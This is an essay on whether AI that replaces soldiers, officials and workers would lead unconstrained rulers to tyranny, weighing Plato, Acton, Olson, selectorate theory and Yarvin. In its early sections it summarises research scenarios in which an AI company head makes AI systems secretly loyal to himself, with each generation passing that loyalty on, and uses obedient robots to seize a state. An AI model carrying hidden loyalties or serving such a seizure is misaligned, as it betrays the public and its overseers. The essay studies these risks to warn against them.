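# Would Rulers Freed from All Constraints Choose Tyranny?

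## The argument and what it leaves unsaid about motive

The constraint-removal argument is a line of reasoning about artificial intelligence (AI) and political power. People who make it start from the observation that rulers have always depended on others: soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their orders, workers to produce what they tax. AI, they go on, could end that dependence, and tyranny would follow. In steps:

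1. Rulers up to now have needed soldiers, officials and workers, and the need to keep their cooperation has limited what rulers could do.
2. AI could do that work for whoever commands it, and a ruler who commanded it would no longer need anyone's cooperation.
3. A ruler able to tyrannise would do so.
4. So once AI ends the dependence, tyranny will follow.

The first two steps are claims about institutions and technology, and researchers have argued them at length. Step 3, the motive premise, is a claim about what rulers want. It usually goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A speed limit holds back only drivers who want to go faster, so abolishing it would not change how the others drive. Whether ending rulers' dependence would change how they treat their subjects likewise depends on what that dependence had been stopping them from doing.

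### The case that AI could replace a ruler's helpers

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how one person or a small group could use AI to seize a state, even an established democracy. They point out that even dictators need many people to staff the army and the administration, and a whole workforce to run the economy, and that any of these people can refuse. One of their examples is the American justice officials who left office in 1973 rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. In an August 2025 interview with Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gave the example of soldiers in Ghana who took power in a coup but ended up handing it back to a more democratic government because so much of society was unhappy with how they ran the country. Dependence on others also limits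 what a leader can openly stand for. Davidson said that someone dismantling a democracy today has to come up with an ideology that supporters can rally behind.

But the need for human cooperation was never a tight constraint. Davidson and colleagues themselves list coups that succeeded with tiny forces: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin), and ten in Ghana in 1981. The plotters didn't need the rest of the army's support, only for it to stay out of the way. And many regimes that needed thousands of willing people to carry out their crimes found them. So the first step holds as a claim about limits, but it doesn't mean that the need for cooperation has kept tyranny away.

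In the second step, the report describes AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers. If such systems matched the human brain in efficiency, an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock by 2030. Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this workforce could end up serving one person or a small group. A head of state could insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. The head of an AI company could make its systems secretly loyal to himself and have each generation of AI build the same loyalty into the next. A handful of people could also keep the strongest systems for their own use. Once in power, the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped him. This argument concerns what advanced AI would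 make feasible. Davidson and colleagues think safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough.

The machines might also refuse. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes the "constitution" in which the AI company Anthropic sets out how its model Claude should behave. Claude is to refuse requests to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If every powerful AI behaved like that, step 2 would fail, because a ruler's machines could refuse him just as his soldiers could. But the refusal might not last. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a professor of political economy, objects that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document, and can rewrite it at any time.

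### What would-be rulers are after

Davidson and colleagues write very little about the aims of people who would seize power. In a footnote they mention personal aggrandisement, ideology, and the belief that holding back would lead to an unacceptable outcome, such as a global catastrophe. They add that they make "no claims about the prevalence of actors" who would try to seize power. In the scenarios they find most plausible, the person begins by wanting much less than total power.

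In the stories Davidson and colleagues invent, none of the people who seize power sets out to make anyone suffer. Dr Nathan Reeves, head of a fictional American AI project, makes its systems secretly loyal to himself because he fears that Pentagon officials will weaponise them. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves surrounds the White House with robots and promises a "more rational governance structure". In another story, officers take over because they believe the civilian government will compromise national security. In a third, a chief executive sends out armed drones after the government moves to break up his company. Each story ends soon after the seizure of power, so the reader never learns how Reeves goes on to govern.

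They write that the concentration of power after a coup "could lead to atrocities", could last indefinitely, and might spread from one country to the whole world. The report aims to prevent coups, and those are good reasons to do so even if atrocities were unlikely. But they don't amount to a prediction that the ruler would tyrannise. When Davidson explained to Filan why he finds such coups believable, he relied on the fact that very many people want more power. But people want power for safety, standing, money or a cause, and someone can want power over others without wanting to use it against them.

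Amodei, who runs Anthropic, comes closer to the motive premise in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that today's autocracies can be only so repressive because they depend on people to carry out the repression, and most people will go only so far in cruelty. An autocracy that used AI instead would be free of that limit. Taken strictly, this too is a claim about what a regime could do, and it becomes a forecast only for a regime that the limit is already holding back.

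Amodei ranks the actors he worries about by their access to AI, their political power and their history of repression, putting the Chinese Communist Party first and AI companies last. Of these criteria, only the history of repression bears on what an actor wants, and it is hard to interpret. A government that represses people who could still overthrow it may be acting from fear, doctrine or malice, and not all of these motives would last once it was no longer in danger.

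### Four forms of tyrannical conduct

Tyranny here means rule that sacrifices subjects' lives, freedom or subsistence to what the ruler wants. This covers much more than torture, because rulers can want very different things.

Cruelty is wanting others to suffer. The Roman biographer Suetonius, who was hostile to the emperor Caligula, reports that Caligula had his executioners kill with many small wounds so that the victims would feel themselves dying.

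Exploitation is wanting what others have, including their labour. King Leopold II of Belgium privately owned the Congo Free State until 1908, and his agents there took hostages and burned villages to make people bring in rubber. Leopold wanted the rubber and would have had no use for the terror if he could have got the rubber without it.

Neglect means not caring what happens to people. For example, a ruler whose machines supply everything he wants might cover the farmland with solar panels and data centres and make no arrangement for the people who lived off it. Davidson and colleagues touch on this danger when they discuss the "resource curse", the tendency of governments funded by oil or minerals to be less accountable to their citizens. They suggest that a state that could live off AI revenue might lose its economic reason to want its citizens to prosper.

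The remaining form is imposed ideals, the desire to remake people. The Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that took power in Cambodia in 1975, emptied the capital within days and marched its inhabitants into the countryside to build an agrarian society without money or private property. A ruler of this kind may sincerely believe he is doing his subjects good.

Real tyrants mix these motives, and the Khmer Rouge showed plenty of cruelty, but the motives are worth separating because AI would affect each one differently. Leopold's agents terrorised people because collecting rubber required human labour. A ruler with robots would have little need for forced labour, though he might still want the land. Automation also makes neglect more dangerous, because an indifferent ruler who doesn't need his subjects' work has less reason to keep them alive. A ruler bent on remaking people would gain new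 tools from AI as well as obedient helpers. Amodei describes systems that could search billions of conversations for pockets of disloyalty, and others that could work on a person's opinions for years. Wealth and automation don't remove the motive for cruelty, because a cruel ruler wants the suffering itself, so the danger from cruelty depends on how many rulers enjoy it.

### Unaccountable rulers who are mild

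Conduct is what a ruler does to people, and structure is who, if anyone, can stop him. Structure does not determine conduct. An elected government with courts and a free press can still do terrible things to a minority, as the United States did in 1942 when it began interning people of Japanese descent. And a ruler whom nobody can vote out or put on trial may govern mildly.

*The Enlightened Absolutists* uses Frederick the Great, king of Prussia in the eighteenth century, as its example. Frederick believed in religious tolerance, a free press and the abolition of torture, but no institution could hold him to any of it. The essay objects that his successors inherited his position without being bound by his values. On the question of motive, his case is evidence only that unaccountable power and fairly decent rule can go together. It is poor evidence about a ruler free of all constraint, because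 Frederick needed his officers, his officials and his landed nobility, and he had hostile neighbours.

The same essay opens with a 2017 email from Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to Elon Musk, their fellow co-founder of OpenAI, about how to set up the company. They thought it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could "become a dictator if you chose to". They did not accuse Musk of wanting to be a dictator, and their objection did not depend on his wanting to be one.

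Designers of constitutions have long reasoned like this. James Madison assumed that men are not angels and wanted institutions that would hold up under bad rulers. One can plan for the worst case without deciding how likely it is. Some philosophers go further and argue that people are wronged simply by living under someone's unchecked power to interfere, even if it is never used. They call this domination. Both arguments give reasons to avoid creating an unaccountable ruler, but neither establishes what such a ruler would do.

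### Supposing the constraints are gone

Suppose the safeguards have failed and the constraints are gone. An unconstrained ruler is a person or small group whom no subject, official, soldier or rival can remove, resist or punish. The AI obeys this ruler, and no foreign power is strong enough to interfere. Every part of this scenario is open to doubt as a forecast, but it is useful because it isolates the premise about motive. When nobody can stop a ruler, his conduct depends on what he wants and what he believes.

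The supposition also removes some reasons for restraint that a ruler would have while gaining power. Davidson told Filan that a president with a loyal robot army would probably use no more force than he had to, and would send protesters home without shooting them all, because it helps a ruler if people still see his rule as legitimate. A ruler whom nobody can resist no longer needs their good opinion, though he might still want it. An unconstrained ruler also has secure power, meaning he has no reason to fear losing it, but he may still be afraid.

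There are four main views of how such a ruler would behave:

- Power without consequences makes tyrants, because a person who never pays for harming others will sooner or later harm them.
- The ruler's own interest would restrain him, because he does better out of thriving subjects than out of ruined ones.
- Security and plenty would make rulers kinder, because much of what rulers have done to their subjects came from fear of losing power or from a shortage of things to go round.
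- A good ruler does more good without checks, because courts, parliaments and rivals obstruct the plans of a benevolent dictator (an unaccountable ruler who governs for the good of the subjects) along with everyone else's.

Only the view that impunity turns rulers into tyrants supports the motive premise. It supports a strong form of the premise, because it applies even to people who had no wish to be tyrants when they took power.

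## The view that power without consequences makes tyrants

### The ring of Gyges

The best-known argument for this view is a story told by Glaucon, a character in Plato's *The Republic*. Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia, climbs into a chasm opened by an earthquake and takes a gold ring from the finger of a corpse. He becomes invisible when he turns the ring's setting inwards and reappears when he turns it outwards. After testing this several times, he gets himself chosen as a messenger to the court, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the kingdom.

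Glaucon asks his listeners to imagine two such rings, one worn by a just man and the other by an unjust man. He claims that both men would act the same way, because nobody would leave other people's property alone if he could safely take what he liked from the market, sleep with anyone he pleased, and kill people or free them from prison as he wished. The claim rests on a theory about where justice comes from. According to this theory, people would most like to wrong others and go unpunished, and they most fear suffering wrongs they can't avenge. Since most people can't wrong others with impunity or protect themselves from being wronged, they agree on laws against wronging one another. Anyone strong enough to stay out of the agreement would be mad to join it, so an unconstrained ruler would have no reason to keep it.

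Glaucon doesn't believe this himself. Plato has him argue it as well as he can so that Socrates will refute it. Glaucon's conclusion is also stronger than the story supports. Gyges commits his crimes to reach the throne, and Glaucon never says how Gyges ruled once he had it. The ring hides its wearer's crimes, so he keeps his good name, but everyone would know who was behind a tyrant's acts, and some people would mind that even if nobody could punish them. The two rings are also imaginary, so Glaucon is relying on what his listeners already expect of people.

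Socrates gives his full answer in the ninth book of *The Republic*, where he accepts much of Glaucon's psychology. He says that everyone has lawless desires, even good people, and that they come out in dreams. In some people law and reason keep these desires few and weak. In the tyrant they have taken over, and he does while awake what others only dream of. He is a slave to the worst part of himself and always wants more than he has. He also lives in fear, and Socrates compares him to a man who owns fifty slaves. In the city the owner has nothing to fear, because the other citizens would come to his aid. If a god carried him off into a wilderness with his family and slaves, he would be terrified of the slaves and would have to flatter them. Socrates concludes that the most unjust man is also the most miserable, "whether seen or unseen by gods and men", so the conclusion also applies to a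 man whose magic ring makes him invisible.

If this argument succeeds, it settles whether tyranny is good for the tyrant. It gives a wise person a reason to refuse the ring, but it doesn't imply that many people would refuse, and Socrates himself says that a tyrant "grows worse from having power". Loyal robot soldiers would also relieve part of the tyrant's misery, since they would give the master in the wilderness protectors again, but the tyrant's appetites would be as hard to satisfy as before.

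Plato was even more pessimistic in *Laws*, a late dialogue. Its main speaker, an unnamed Athenian, imagines someone who fully understands that a ruler should put the public interest first and then rules a state without answering to anyone. The Athenian says this person would never live by that principle, because human nature would keep pushing him to grab things for himself. He allows an exception for someone born with divine favour, who would need no laws over him, but thinks such a nature exists nowhere "except in small degree".

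Herodotus's *Histories* had already given a similar argument to Otanes, a Persian who wanted to replace the monarchy with popular rule. Otanes says that a monarch's power would stir even the best man on earth to thoughts he never used to have. He adds that monarchs envy the best of their subjects and enjoy the company of the worst, even though a man who has every good thing ought to be free of envy.

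### Acton's quarrel with Creighton

The saying "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" comes from a letter that Lord Acton, a Catholic historian, wrote on 5 April 1887 to Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman who was publishing a history of the papacy. *Acton-Creighton Correspondence* shows the two men arguing about how historians should judge popes and kings. Acton had reviewed two of Creighton's volumes and couldn't understand how Creighton could call the later medieval papacy tolerant and enlightened when popes from Innocent III onwards had built up the Inquisition, with its own tribunal, officials and laws. He also thought Creighton gave people in high office the benefit of the doubt. Acton wanted historians to do the opposite and suspect people more the more power they had held, because no court could try such people in their lifetimes and history had to make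 up for it.

So the famous sentence began as advice about the burden of proof. Acton backed it with examples. He had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots, and that William III ordered a minister to wipe out a Scottish clan. He didn't compare powerful people with others, or the same people before and after they gained power. In his next sentence, he wrote that great men are almost always bad men, even when they have influence without authority. That makes the saying harder to use as evidence. If he was right, part of what looks like corruption is a selection effect, meaning that people who gain power differ from people in general because of how they gained it.

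Creighton replied four days later and conceded much of the argument. He agreed that the morality of powerful men is almost always lower than that of the mass of men, but thought there was usually a point "below which they cannot sink with impunity". An unconstrained ruler would have no such point. Creighton still didn't accept that persecutors were simply wicked. Many of them, he argued, sincerely thought that heresy threatened society, just as people in England had once thought it right to hang sheep-stealers. He considered it dangerous to hold a clear and definite ideal of society, writing that the medieval Church had held one and the result was the Inquisition.

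### Temptation, self-justification and lost dependence

Several different processes could lead from impunity to tyranny. In the one Glaucon describes, the ruler has always wanted certain things at other people's expense and can now take them without being punished, so his character needn't change at all. The danger grows with time, because a ruler whom nobody can remove has to keep resisting temptation for as long as he rules. Suppose, for illustration, that he has a one-in-fifty chance each year of giving in to some serious temptation. Over fifty years, the chance that he gives in at least once is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, though one crime is not yet a tyranny. By the same arithmetic, a tyrant with a small chance each year of reforming would probably reform in the end, but he couldn't bring back the people he had killed.

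Self-justification changes what the ruler believes. He either harms people and then persuades himself that he was right to, or starts with an ideal that seems to require the harm. Creighton observed that wrongdoing for the sake of an idea or an institution troubles the conscience less than wrongdoing for oneself. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about a single AI project that outstrips the rest of the world, warns that people might commit atrocities and justify them to themselves as "safer". A ruler can become a tyrant this way without any cruel or greedy wish. Colleagues who object, newspapers that mock and opponents who win elections ordinarily make such self-justification harder, but an unconstrained ruler can choose whom to listen to.

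People who need each other also have reasons to treat each other well, and a ruler who needs nobody loses those reasons. The same essay suggests that people in a society stay decent because they have broadly similar power, influence one another and depend on one another, and that power corrupts by insulating its holder from this pressure. The idea is plausible, but the essay offers no data for it. According to a footnote, the account came from thinking the matter through and asking language models about the prominent theories.

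Price and Van Vugt (2014), in *The evolution of leader–follower reciprocity*, give a more exact version of this view, based on evolutionary psychology. Leaders often make sacrifices for their group. A war leader, for example, risks his life for a victory that benefits everyone in it. Price and Van Vugt propose that followers reward leaders with prestige by deferring to them, sharing with them and helping them in hard times. Each follower would do best to enjoy the leader's services and leave the rewarding to others, so followers also punish or shun anyone who treats a useful leader with disrespect.

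How long this exchange lasts depends on bargaining power, meaning each side's ability to benefit or harm the other. If followers can leave or depose their leader, he has to make himself useful to keep his rank. If they can do neither, he can keep it by threatening them. Price and Van Vugt expect leaders to use threats when they can, because this spares them the burden of being useful. They think evolution prepared people for both kinds of relationship, and that people switch between them according to the balance of power they perceive. A leader might therefore become coercive without working out that he would benefit from it.

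Price and Van Vugt's main illustration comes from hunter-gatherers. Nomadic bands usually have 25 to 50 members, and people who dislike a domineering leader can join another band, so leaders have to rely on persuasion. On the Pacific Northwest Coast of America, rivers full of salmon supported settled villages of 500 to 800 people. Chiefs controlled access to the salmon, and people who wanted to leave had few places to go. Slavery is rare among hunter-gatherers, but it was common there, and slaves made up 7 to 15 per cent of a typical community. The people of the coast didn't farm, so farming can't explain the difference. But they differed from nomads in more than their ability to leave. Large villages are harder to organise, and a salmon run is more worth seizing than scattered game. Price and Van Vugt also acknowledge that many evolutionary researchers don't accept direct exchange as an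 explanation of cooperation in groups.

The theory only partly supports the motive premise. It explains why a ruler would stop serving subjects he didn't need. But it predicts coercion because coercion is an easy way for a leader to get what he wants, and a ruler with enough machines could have food and labour without coercing anyone. He could also be generous while giving up very little. Machines might not give him other people's deference, though, and Price and Van Vugt consider high status the main benefit of leading. So their theory gives more reason to expect neglect and enforced submission than mass killing.

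### The case in the age of AI

In August 2026 a pseudonymous writer called cousin_it defended the pessimistic view in a debate with Seth Herd on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI. They were debating how risky it would be if powerful AI obeyed one person or a few. cousin_it based his case on the gap in power between ruler and subjects. He argued that the more absolute and less accountable the power, the worse the subjects usually had it. His chief example was Leopold II, who was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. The ruler's character was the same in both places, so it can't explain the difference. This is a better comparison than any in Acton's letter. But Belgium and the Congo also differed in other ways, such as the Congo having rubber when Belgium had none.

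cousin_it accepted that a ruler with AI would have no use for forced labour, but he didn't think this would protect anyone. The early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans either, and it took their land. Perhaps a ruler would have so much land and wealth that he could easily spare some for his favourite creatures. But then, cousin_it asked, why should existing people be the favourites? The ruler could create new creatures that he liked better, or keep some people and discard the rest.

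Next, cousin_it considered a ruler who means well. Such a ruler could still impose his religion or ideology on everyone. He might order conversion therapy for gay people or try to create a "New Soviet Man". A wise AI adviser might talk him out of it, but cousin_it expected rulers to refuse such advisers, since they have always wanted yes-men and would now want a yes-man AI. Flattered by his AI, the ruler could lose touch with reality and come to see other people as less important or less real.

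Optimists will find this part of the case hardest to answer, because a person can want to reform everyone else however rich and safe he is. The argument holds only if he would want to enforce his creed as well as hold it. Many believers seem content to persuade, but almost none of them has ever had the power to do more, so it is hard to know how many would stay content.

### India's famines

cousin_it also used India to argue that people are safer when they have power over their own affairs. Under British rule, he wrote, India had regular famines that killed many millions, and with independence the famines stopped instantly and never happened again. The economist Amartya Sen has long defended a more careful claim. In his 1999 essay *Democracy as a Universal Value*, Sen wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent and democratic country with a relatively free press.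 His explanation is that famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, and that a government facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers has to make one.

The dates broadly fit. The Bengal famine of 1943, the last before independence, killed between two and three million people, and India has had no famine on that scale since. But independence can't have been enough. China was independent too, and a famine there between 1958 and 1961 killed an estimated 23 to 30 million people. Unlike China, India had elections and a press that could report hunger. The economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found support for this explanation in India after independence, where higher newspaper circulation and greater electoral accountability went with more generous disaster relief.

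Sen's critics dispute whether the record is free of exceptions. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, offers the 1966–67 famine in the Indian state of Bihar as a counterexample and notes that Sen's argument rests partly on assumptions about human motivation. Rubin (2009), in *The Merits of Democracy in Famine Protection*, tests Sen's claim against Bihar, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Sen warned in 2003 that it would be "a misapprehension to believe that democracy solves the problem of hunger". So cousin_it's "instantly" and "never" are too strong, though a milder version of his claim is still defensible.

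Kenya is a more important exception for the question of motive. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, names it as the only African country to have avoided famine entirely since independence, though it had not been a democracy. This doesn't contradict Sen's claim, because he never said that every undemocratic government lets its people starve. But it counts against the idea that impunity is enough to make rulers tyrants. Kenya's rulers were not free of all constraint, but they didn't need the threat of losing a fair election to keep their people from famine.

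The Bengal famine is also a case of neglect more than of cruelty. The British government of India answered to London, and it was fighting a world war. In late December 1942, the authorities seized rice from mills and warehouses in and around Calcutta out of concern for what they called the city's "priority classes". People in the countryside were a lower priority. Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, start from the fact that governments can prevent famine deaths and sometimes don't, and their title suggests this is because inaction can be politically rational. That is a serious warning about unaccountable rulers who must give something up to save people, but it is a weaker guide to how a ruler would act if saving them required almost no sacrifice.

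### Power or the struggle for power

A similar objection applies to nearly every example in this debate. Elizabeth I had reason to fear Mary, who had a claim to her throne. The popes who ran the Inquisition were constrained too, and Creighton told Acton that nobody was "more trammeled" by a representative position than popes were. Even the tyrant in *The Republic* lives in constant fear. All past rulers had to win power and hold it against rivals, and that struggle favours the ruthless and gives rulers reasons to strike first. The behaviour blamed on power may therefore come from fighting for it. Herd went further and argued that secure power would make most rulers better people, but the reply doesn't need that claim. If no ruler has ever been free of rivals, history doesn't directly show whether such a ruler would be tyrannical or kind.

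Psychologists can avoid part of the difficulty by assigning power at random in a laboratory, so that nobody has to fight for it. The historical record is also of some use, because rulers have harmed people who were no threat to them. Fear of losing the throne can explain why a king murders his cousin, but not Leopold's abuses in the Congo, where the villagers were in no position to overthrow him. Someone who blames the struggle for power has to blame scarcity as well to explain cases like that.

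Persecution for the sake of a creed doesn't fit either explanation as well. An inquisitor who believes heretics are leading their neighbours to damnation has a reason to burn them even if his own position is safe and his treasury is full.

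## The view that a ruler's own interest would restrain him

A ruler often loses by wronging his subjects even when nobody can punish him, though Glaucon assumed that such a man would gain. If a king takes his farmers' seed corn, he has no harvest to tax the next year, and if he kills the farmers, he has no army either. Several writers have concluded that even a thoroughly selfish ruler would govern tolerably as long as he felt secure enough to think ahead.

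Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651), written during the English civil wars. He wanted a sovereign whom no subject could lawfully resist or punish, so he had to explain why such a sovereign wouldn't prey on everyone. He answered that a monarch's private interest is very close to the public interest, because a monarch's riches, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength and reputation of his subjects". No king, he argued, is rich or safe if his people are too poor or too divided to fight his enemies. Hobbes admitted that a king might ruin a subject to enrich a favourite, but he thought assemblies had more favourites to enrich. He also thought the worst a sovereign was likely to do was slight compared with the miseries of civil war.

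Hobbes's argument depends on the king getting his money and safety only from his subjects, who pay his taxes and serve as his soldiers. John Locke, who opposed absolute monarchy, described the same relationship less kindly a generation later. He wrote that an absolute monarch will stop his subjects from hurting one another for the same reason that a farmer keeps his animals from fighting, because they work for his profit.

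### The stationary bandit

The economist Mancur Olson begins *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) with a remark by a monarchist in a poor village in southern Italy, who said that a king looks after his country because he owns it, just as a homeowner fixes bad wiring. Olson disliked the conclusion but couldn't deny that an owner has a reason to keep his property productive.

Olson drew on the China of the 1920s, where warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily but also defeated the army of a roving bandit called White Wolf, and most people in the territory apparently much preferred Feng to the bandits. Olson's explanation is that a roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out does better by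 taking only part of each harvest, since people who keep the rest will plant again. He also has a reason to forbid murder and maiming, because the victims would have paid him taxes. He will pay for public goods, such as peace and order, when they raise taxable income enough to justify the expense.

Olson calls this ruler a stationary bandit and compares him to a rancher, who makes sure that his cattle have water and protection. The self-interest that leads the bandit to provide order also leads him to take as much as he can from his subjects. He wants more than one man can eat or wear. Olson thinks that palaces are a small part of what autocrats cost their subjects, and that most of the cost comes from their desire for armies, prestige and more territory.

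The bandit's interest restrains him only if he also expects to stay. Suppose a herd is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last one year gains by seizing the herd, while one who expects to last thirty years can collect 300 by leaving it alone. Olson thinks this gave subjects good reason to be sincere when they wished their king a long life. Secure power would therefore remove one of the main reasons autocrats have had for plundering their subjects.

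A ruler's own interest wouldn't remove all the dangers of absolute rule. As Olson points out, nobody can hold an absolute ruler to a promise, so his subjects can never be sure that he won't seize what they build, and they invest less than they would under a government that courts can overrule. According to Olson, there has never been a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property and contracts.

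### The bandit's arithmetic

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this account into a formal model. The ruler sets the tax rate, *t*, at the level that brings in the most revenue. He then spends on public goods for as long as *t* times the added output is more than the cost.

Suppose that people work less as taxes rise, so that output is 100(1 − *t*), where *t* is the tax rate. The ruler's revenue is then 100*t*(1 − *t*). A tax of 20 per cent brings in 16, and so does a tax of 80 per cent, because output has fallen to 20. Revenue peaks at *t* = 0.5, where output is 50 and the ruler takes 25, so he stops there because a higher rate would bring in less.

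Suppose he can spend 1 on a public good, such as clinics that keep workers healthy, and this raises output by 3. Half of the increase comes to him as tax, so he gets back 1.5 and builds the clinics. If they raised output by only 1.8, the country would still gain 0.8 after the expense, but he would get back only 0.9 and wouldn't build them. At a tax rate of one half, he pays only for projects that raise output by at least twice their cost.

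How much the bandit restrains himself depends on how much he loses when his subjects produce less. McGuire and Olson show this by comparing him with a democratic majority that cares only about itself. Members of the majority earn wages and profits as well as collecting taxes, so they lose both income and tax revenue when high taxes shrink the economy. They therefore take less from everyone else than an autocrat would, and a majority that earns a large enough share of the country's income takes nothing.

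AI could reverse this incentive. Suppose machines have replaced most human workers, subjects now produce only a tenth of the output, and the clinics help only the subjects. The same improvement in health now adds 0.3 to output instead of 3. The ruler gets back 0.15 for every 1 he spends, so he closes the clinics. If he spends the 1 on machines he owns and raises their output by 3, he keeps all of it.

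The ruler loses his reason to pay for the clinics only if machines drive down the value of what people produce. A fall in people's share of the economy isn't enough. If machines made the country ten times richer while people went on producing as much as ever, the clinics would still add 3 and the ruler would still get back 1.5.

People also use land and electricity that the ruler could give to machines. If subjects produce a tenth of what they once did, he can collect at most 2.5 a year from them. If machines would earn him 10 a year with the same land and electricity, leaving his subjects where they are costs him 7.5 a year, and a ruler who cared only about revenue would clear them off the land. Olson's rancher would likewise stop watering his cattle if he could make more money by covering the pasture with solar panels.

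### Buying support

A ruler who doesn't need his subjects' work may still need their support. Selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), assumes that leaders want to stay in power and explains what they have to spend to keep the support they need. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose backing he needs to stay in power.

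A leader can pay supporters with private goods, such as cash and lucrative posts, or with public goods, such as roads and honest courts, which benefit everybody. Which is cheaper depends on how many supporters he needs. If he has a million dollars to spend, he can give ten generals $100,000 each. A million voters would get only a dollar each, and they would probably rather have a road. So the theory predicts that leaders will provide public goods when they need many supporters and bribes when they need few.

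Small coalitions can also be cheap to keep. If a leader needs ten backers out of a selectorate of 10,000, a backer who deserts him for a rival has roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of a place in the rival's coalition. The backer will tolerate a lot before deserting, so the leader can keep more of the money for himself. The theory fits cousin_it's contrast between Leopold II's two countries. Leopold needed ministers and a parliament to rule Belgium, but only agents and a hired army to rule the Congo.

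Suppose a ruler no longer needs any supporters. He has nobody to bribe, and providing public goods wins him no useful support. If he collects 25 and used to spend 15 on staying in power, he can now spend all 25 as he likes. Selectorate theory predicts this increase but doesn't predict how he will use the money. He could build hospitals or palaces, or pay for a war against a people he hates, without putting his position at risk. The theory therefore supports the claim that AI would deprive subjects of their leverage, but not the motive premise.

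The predicted outcome is worse for a ruler who still needs a few people, such as the ten engineers who can shut down his AI. He has to keep them happy, and the cheapest way is to enrich them at everyone else's expense.

### Fnargl

In 2007 Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged under the name Mencius Moldbug, imagined a ruler who needed no support. Fnargl is an alien who comes to Earth and wants only gold. No weapon can hurt him, and he can kill anyone by snapping his fingers, but he needs humans to mine the gold. Yarvin argued that such a ruler would govern rather well, because starving people mine very little gold and people at war with each other mine less than people at peace. Fnargl also has no reason to censor newspapers or run a secret police, because nothing people say or plan can harm him.

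The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discusses the story in *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), a critique of Yarvin and other writers who want to bring back monarchy. In Alexander's summary, a secure and selfish monarch would take a small portion of the taxes and otherwise do all he could to make the country rich and peaceful. Olson's reasoning gives cause to doubt that the portion would be small, because Fnargl would take whatever share brought him the most gold, which is half in the example above.

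Yarvin soon admitted that rule by Fnargl had "a number of unsolvable problems". In *The Fnargland Grand Challenge* (2007), a post on his blog Unqualified Reservations, he tried again with a new volcanic island, 300 miles on each side. A yachtsman finds a gold ring there that makes him invulnerable and able to kill anyone on the island. The ring resembles the ring of Gyges, but its finder sets up a company to own it and tries to maximise the company's value. Unlike Fnargl, he has to attract settlers, because the island starts out empty and people who dislike his terms can stay away. Even so, Yarvin conceded that the ruler might make the most money by admitting only "a few very special rich people", so a ruler's self-interest may protect only the few people who are useful to him.

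Yarvin's practical proposals didn't rely on the ruler's self-interest alone. Alexander recalls in a later essay, *Moldbug Sold Out*, that the early Yarvin wanted city-states that people could easily move between and a board that could remove the ruler. One worry is that a state run for profit might lock its residents in and work them as slaves. *Reading Moldbug* (2015), a blogger's summary of one of Yarvin's posts, says he replied by asking what this would do to property values and how profitable it had been for North Korea. The blogger was not persuaded. North Korea is very poor, but the Kim family has held power there for three generations and lives in luxury, and a ruler who likes being obeyed may be content with that.

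### Alexander's objections

Alexander said in 2014 that he no longer agreed with everything in the FAQ. In particular, he said its opening part, on whether the world is getting worse, was weaker than it should be. His objections to the idea of the secure, selfish ruler are in later parts.

Alexander argues first that real monarchs were never secure. Yarvin had written that Hitler and Stalin had to manage public opinion through propaganda and violence, while Elizabeth I could lose her throne only by being killed. Alexander replies that this gave her more to fear, since a politician who loses an election can retire to the country. He notes that only about thirty of 84 Roman emperors died of anything like natural causes. This is a good reason not to treat historical kings as examples of Fnargl. It doesn't apply to an unconstrained ruler, who is safe by definition, though he may not feel safe.

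Alexander's more damaging objection is that admirers of monarchy assume a selfish king wants to make as much money as possible, when he might want almost anything. Henry VIII wanted to marry Anne Boleyn, and broke with the Church in Rome to do it. In 1987 the dictator of Burma cancelled the country's banknotes so that he could issue new ones in multiples of nine, a number he liked, and many people lost their savings.

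Yarvin's story is reassuring largely because Fnargl wants only gold. His subjects dig it for him, so nearly anything that harms them leaves him with less. A ruler who burns heretics also loses a taxpayer each time, but he may think the loss worth it, and a richer ruler can afford more such losses. Alexander observes that billionaires often stop caring about money and turn to other projects, as Bill Gates did when he began fighting malaria. A ruler who did the same would care less about how much his subjects earned him, and whether they benefited would depend on what he cared about instead.

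Leopold II's rule of the Congo is evidence against the claim that self-interest restrains even rulers who want money. Alexander describes the Congo Free State as run by one man who had overwhelming force and wanted to make as much money as possible, and he puts the deaths at between two and fifteen million. Olson's bandit holds back because people who are taxed too heavily stop working. Leopold's agents used terror to keep villagers working, so the villagers couldn't protect themselves by working less. Leopold also had little reason to be patient, because Asian rubber plantations were going to undercut the Congo's wild rubber. So the pursuit of profit restrains a ruler when willing workers are worth more to him than terrified ones and he expects to need them for a long time.

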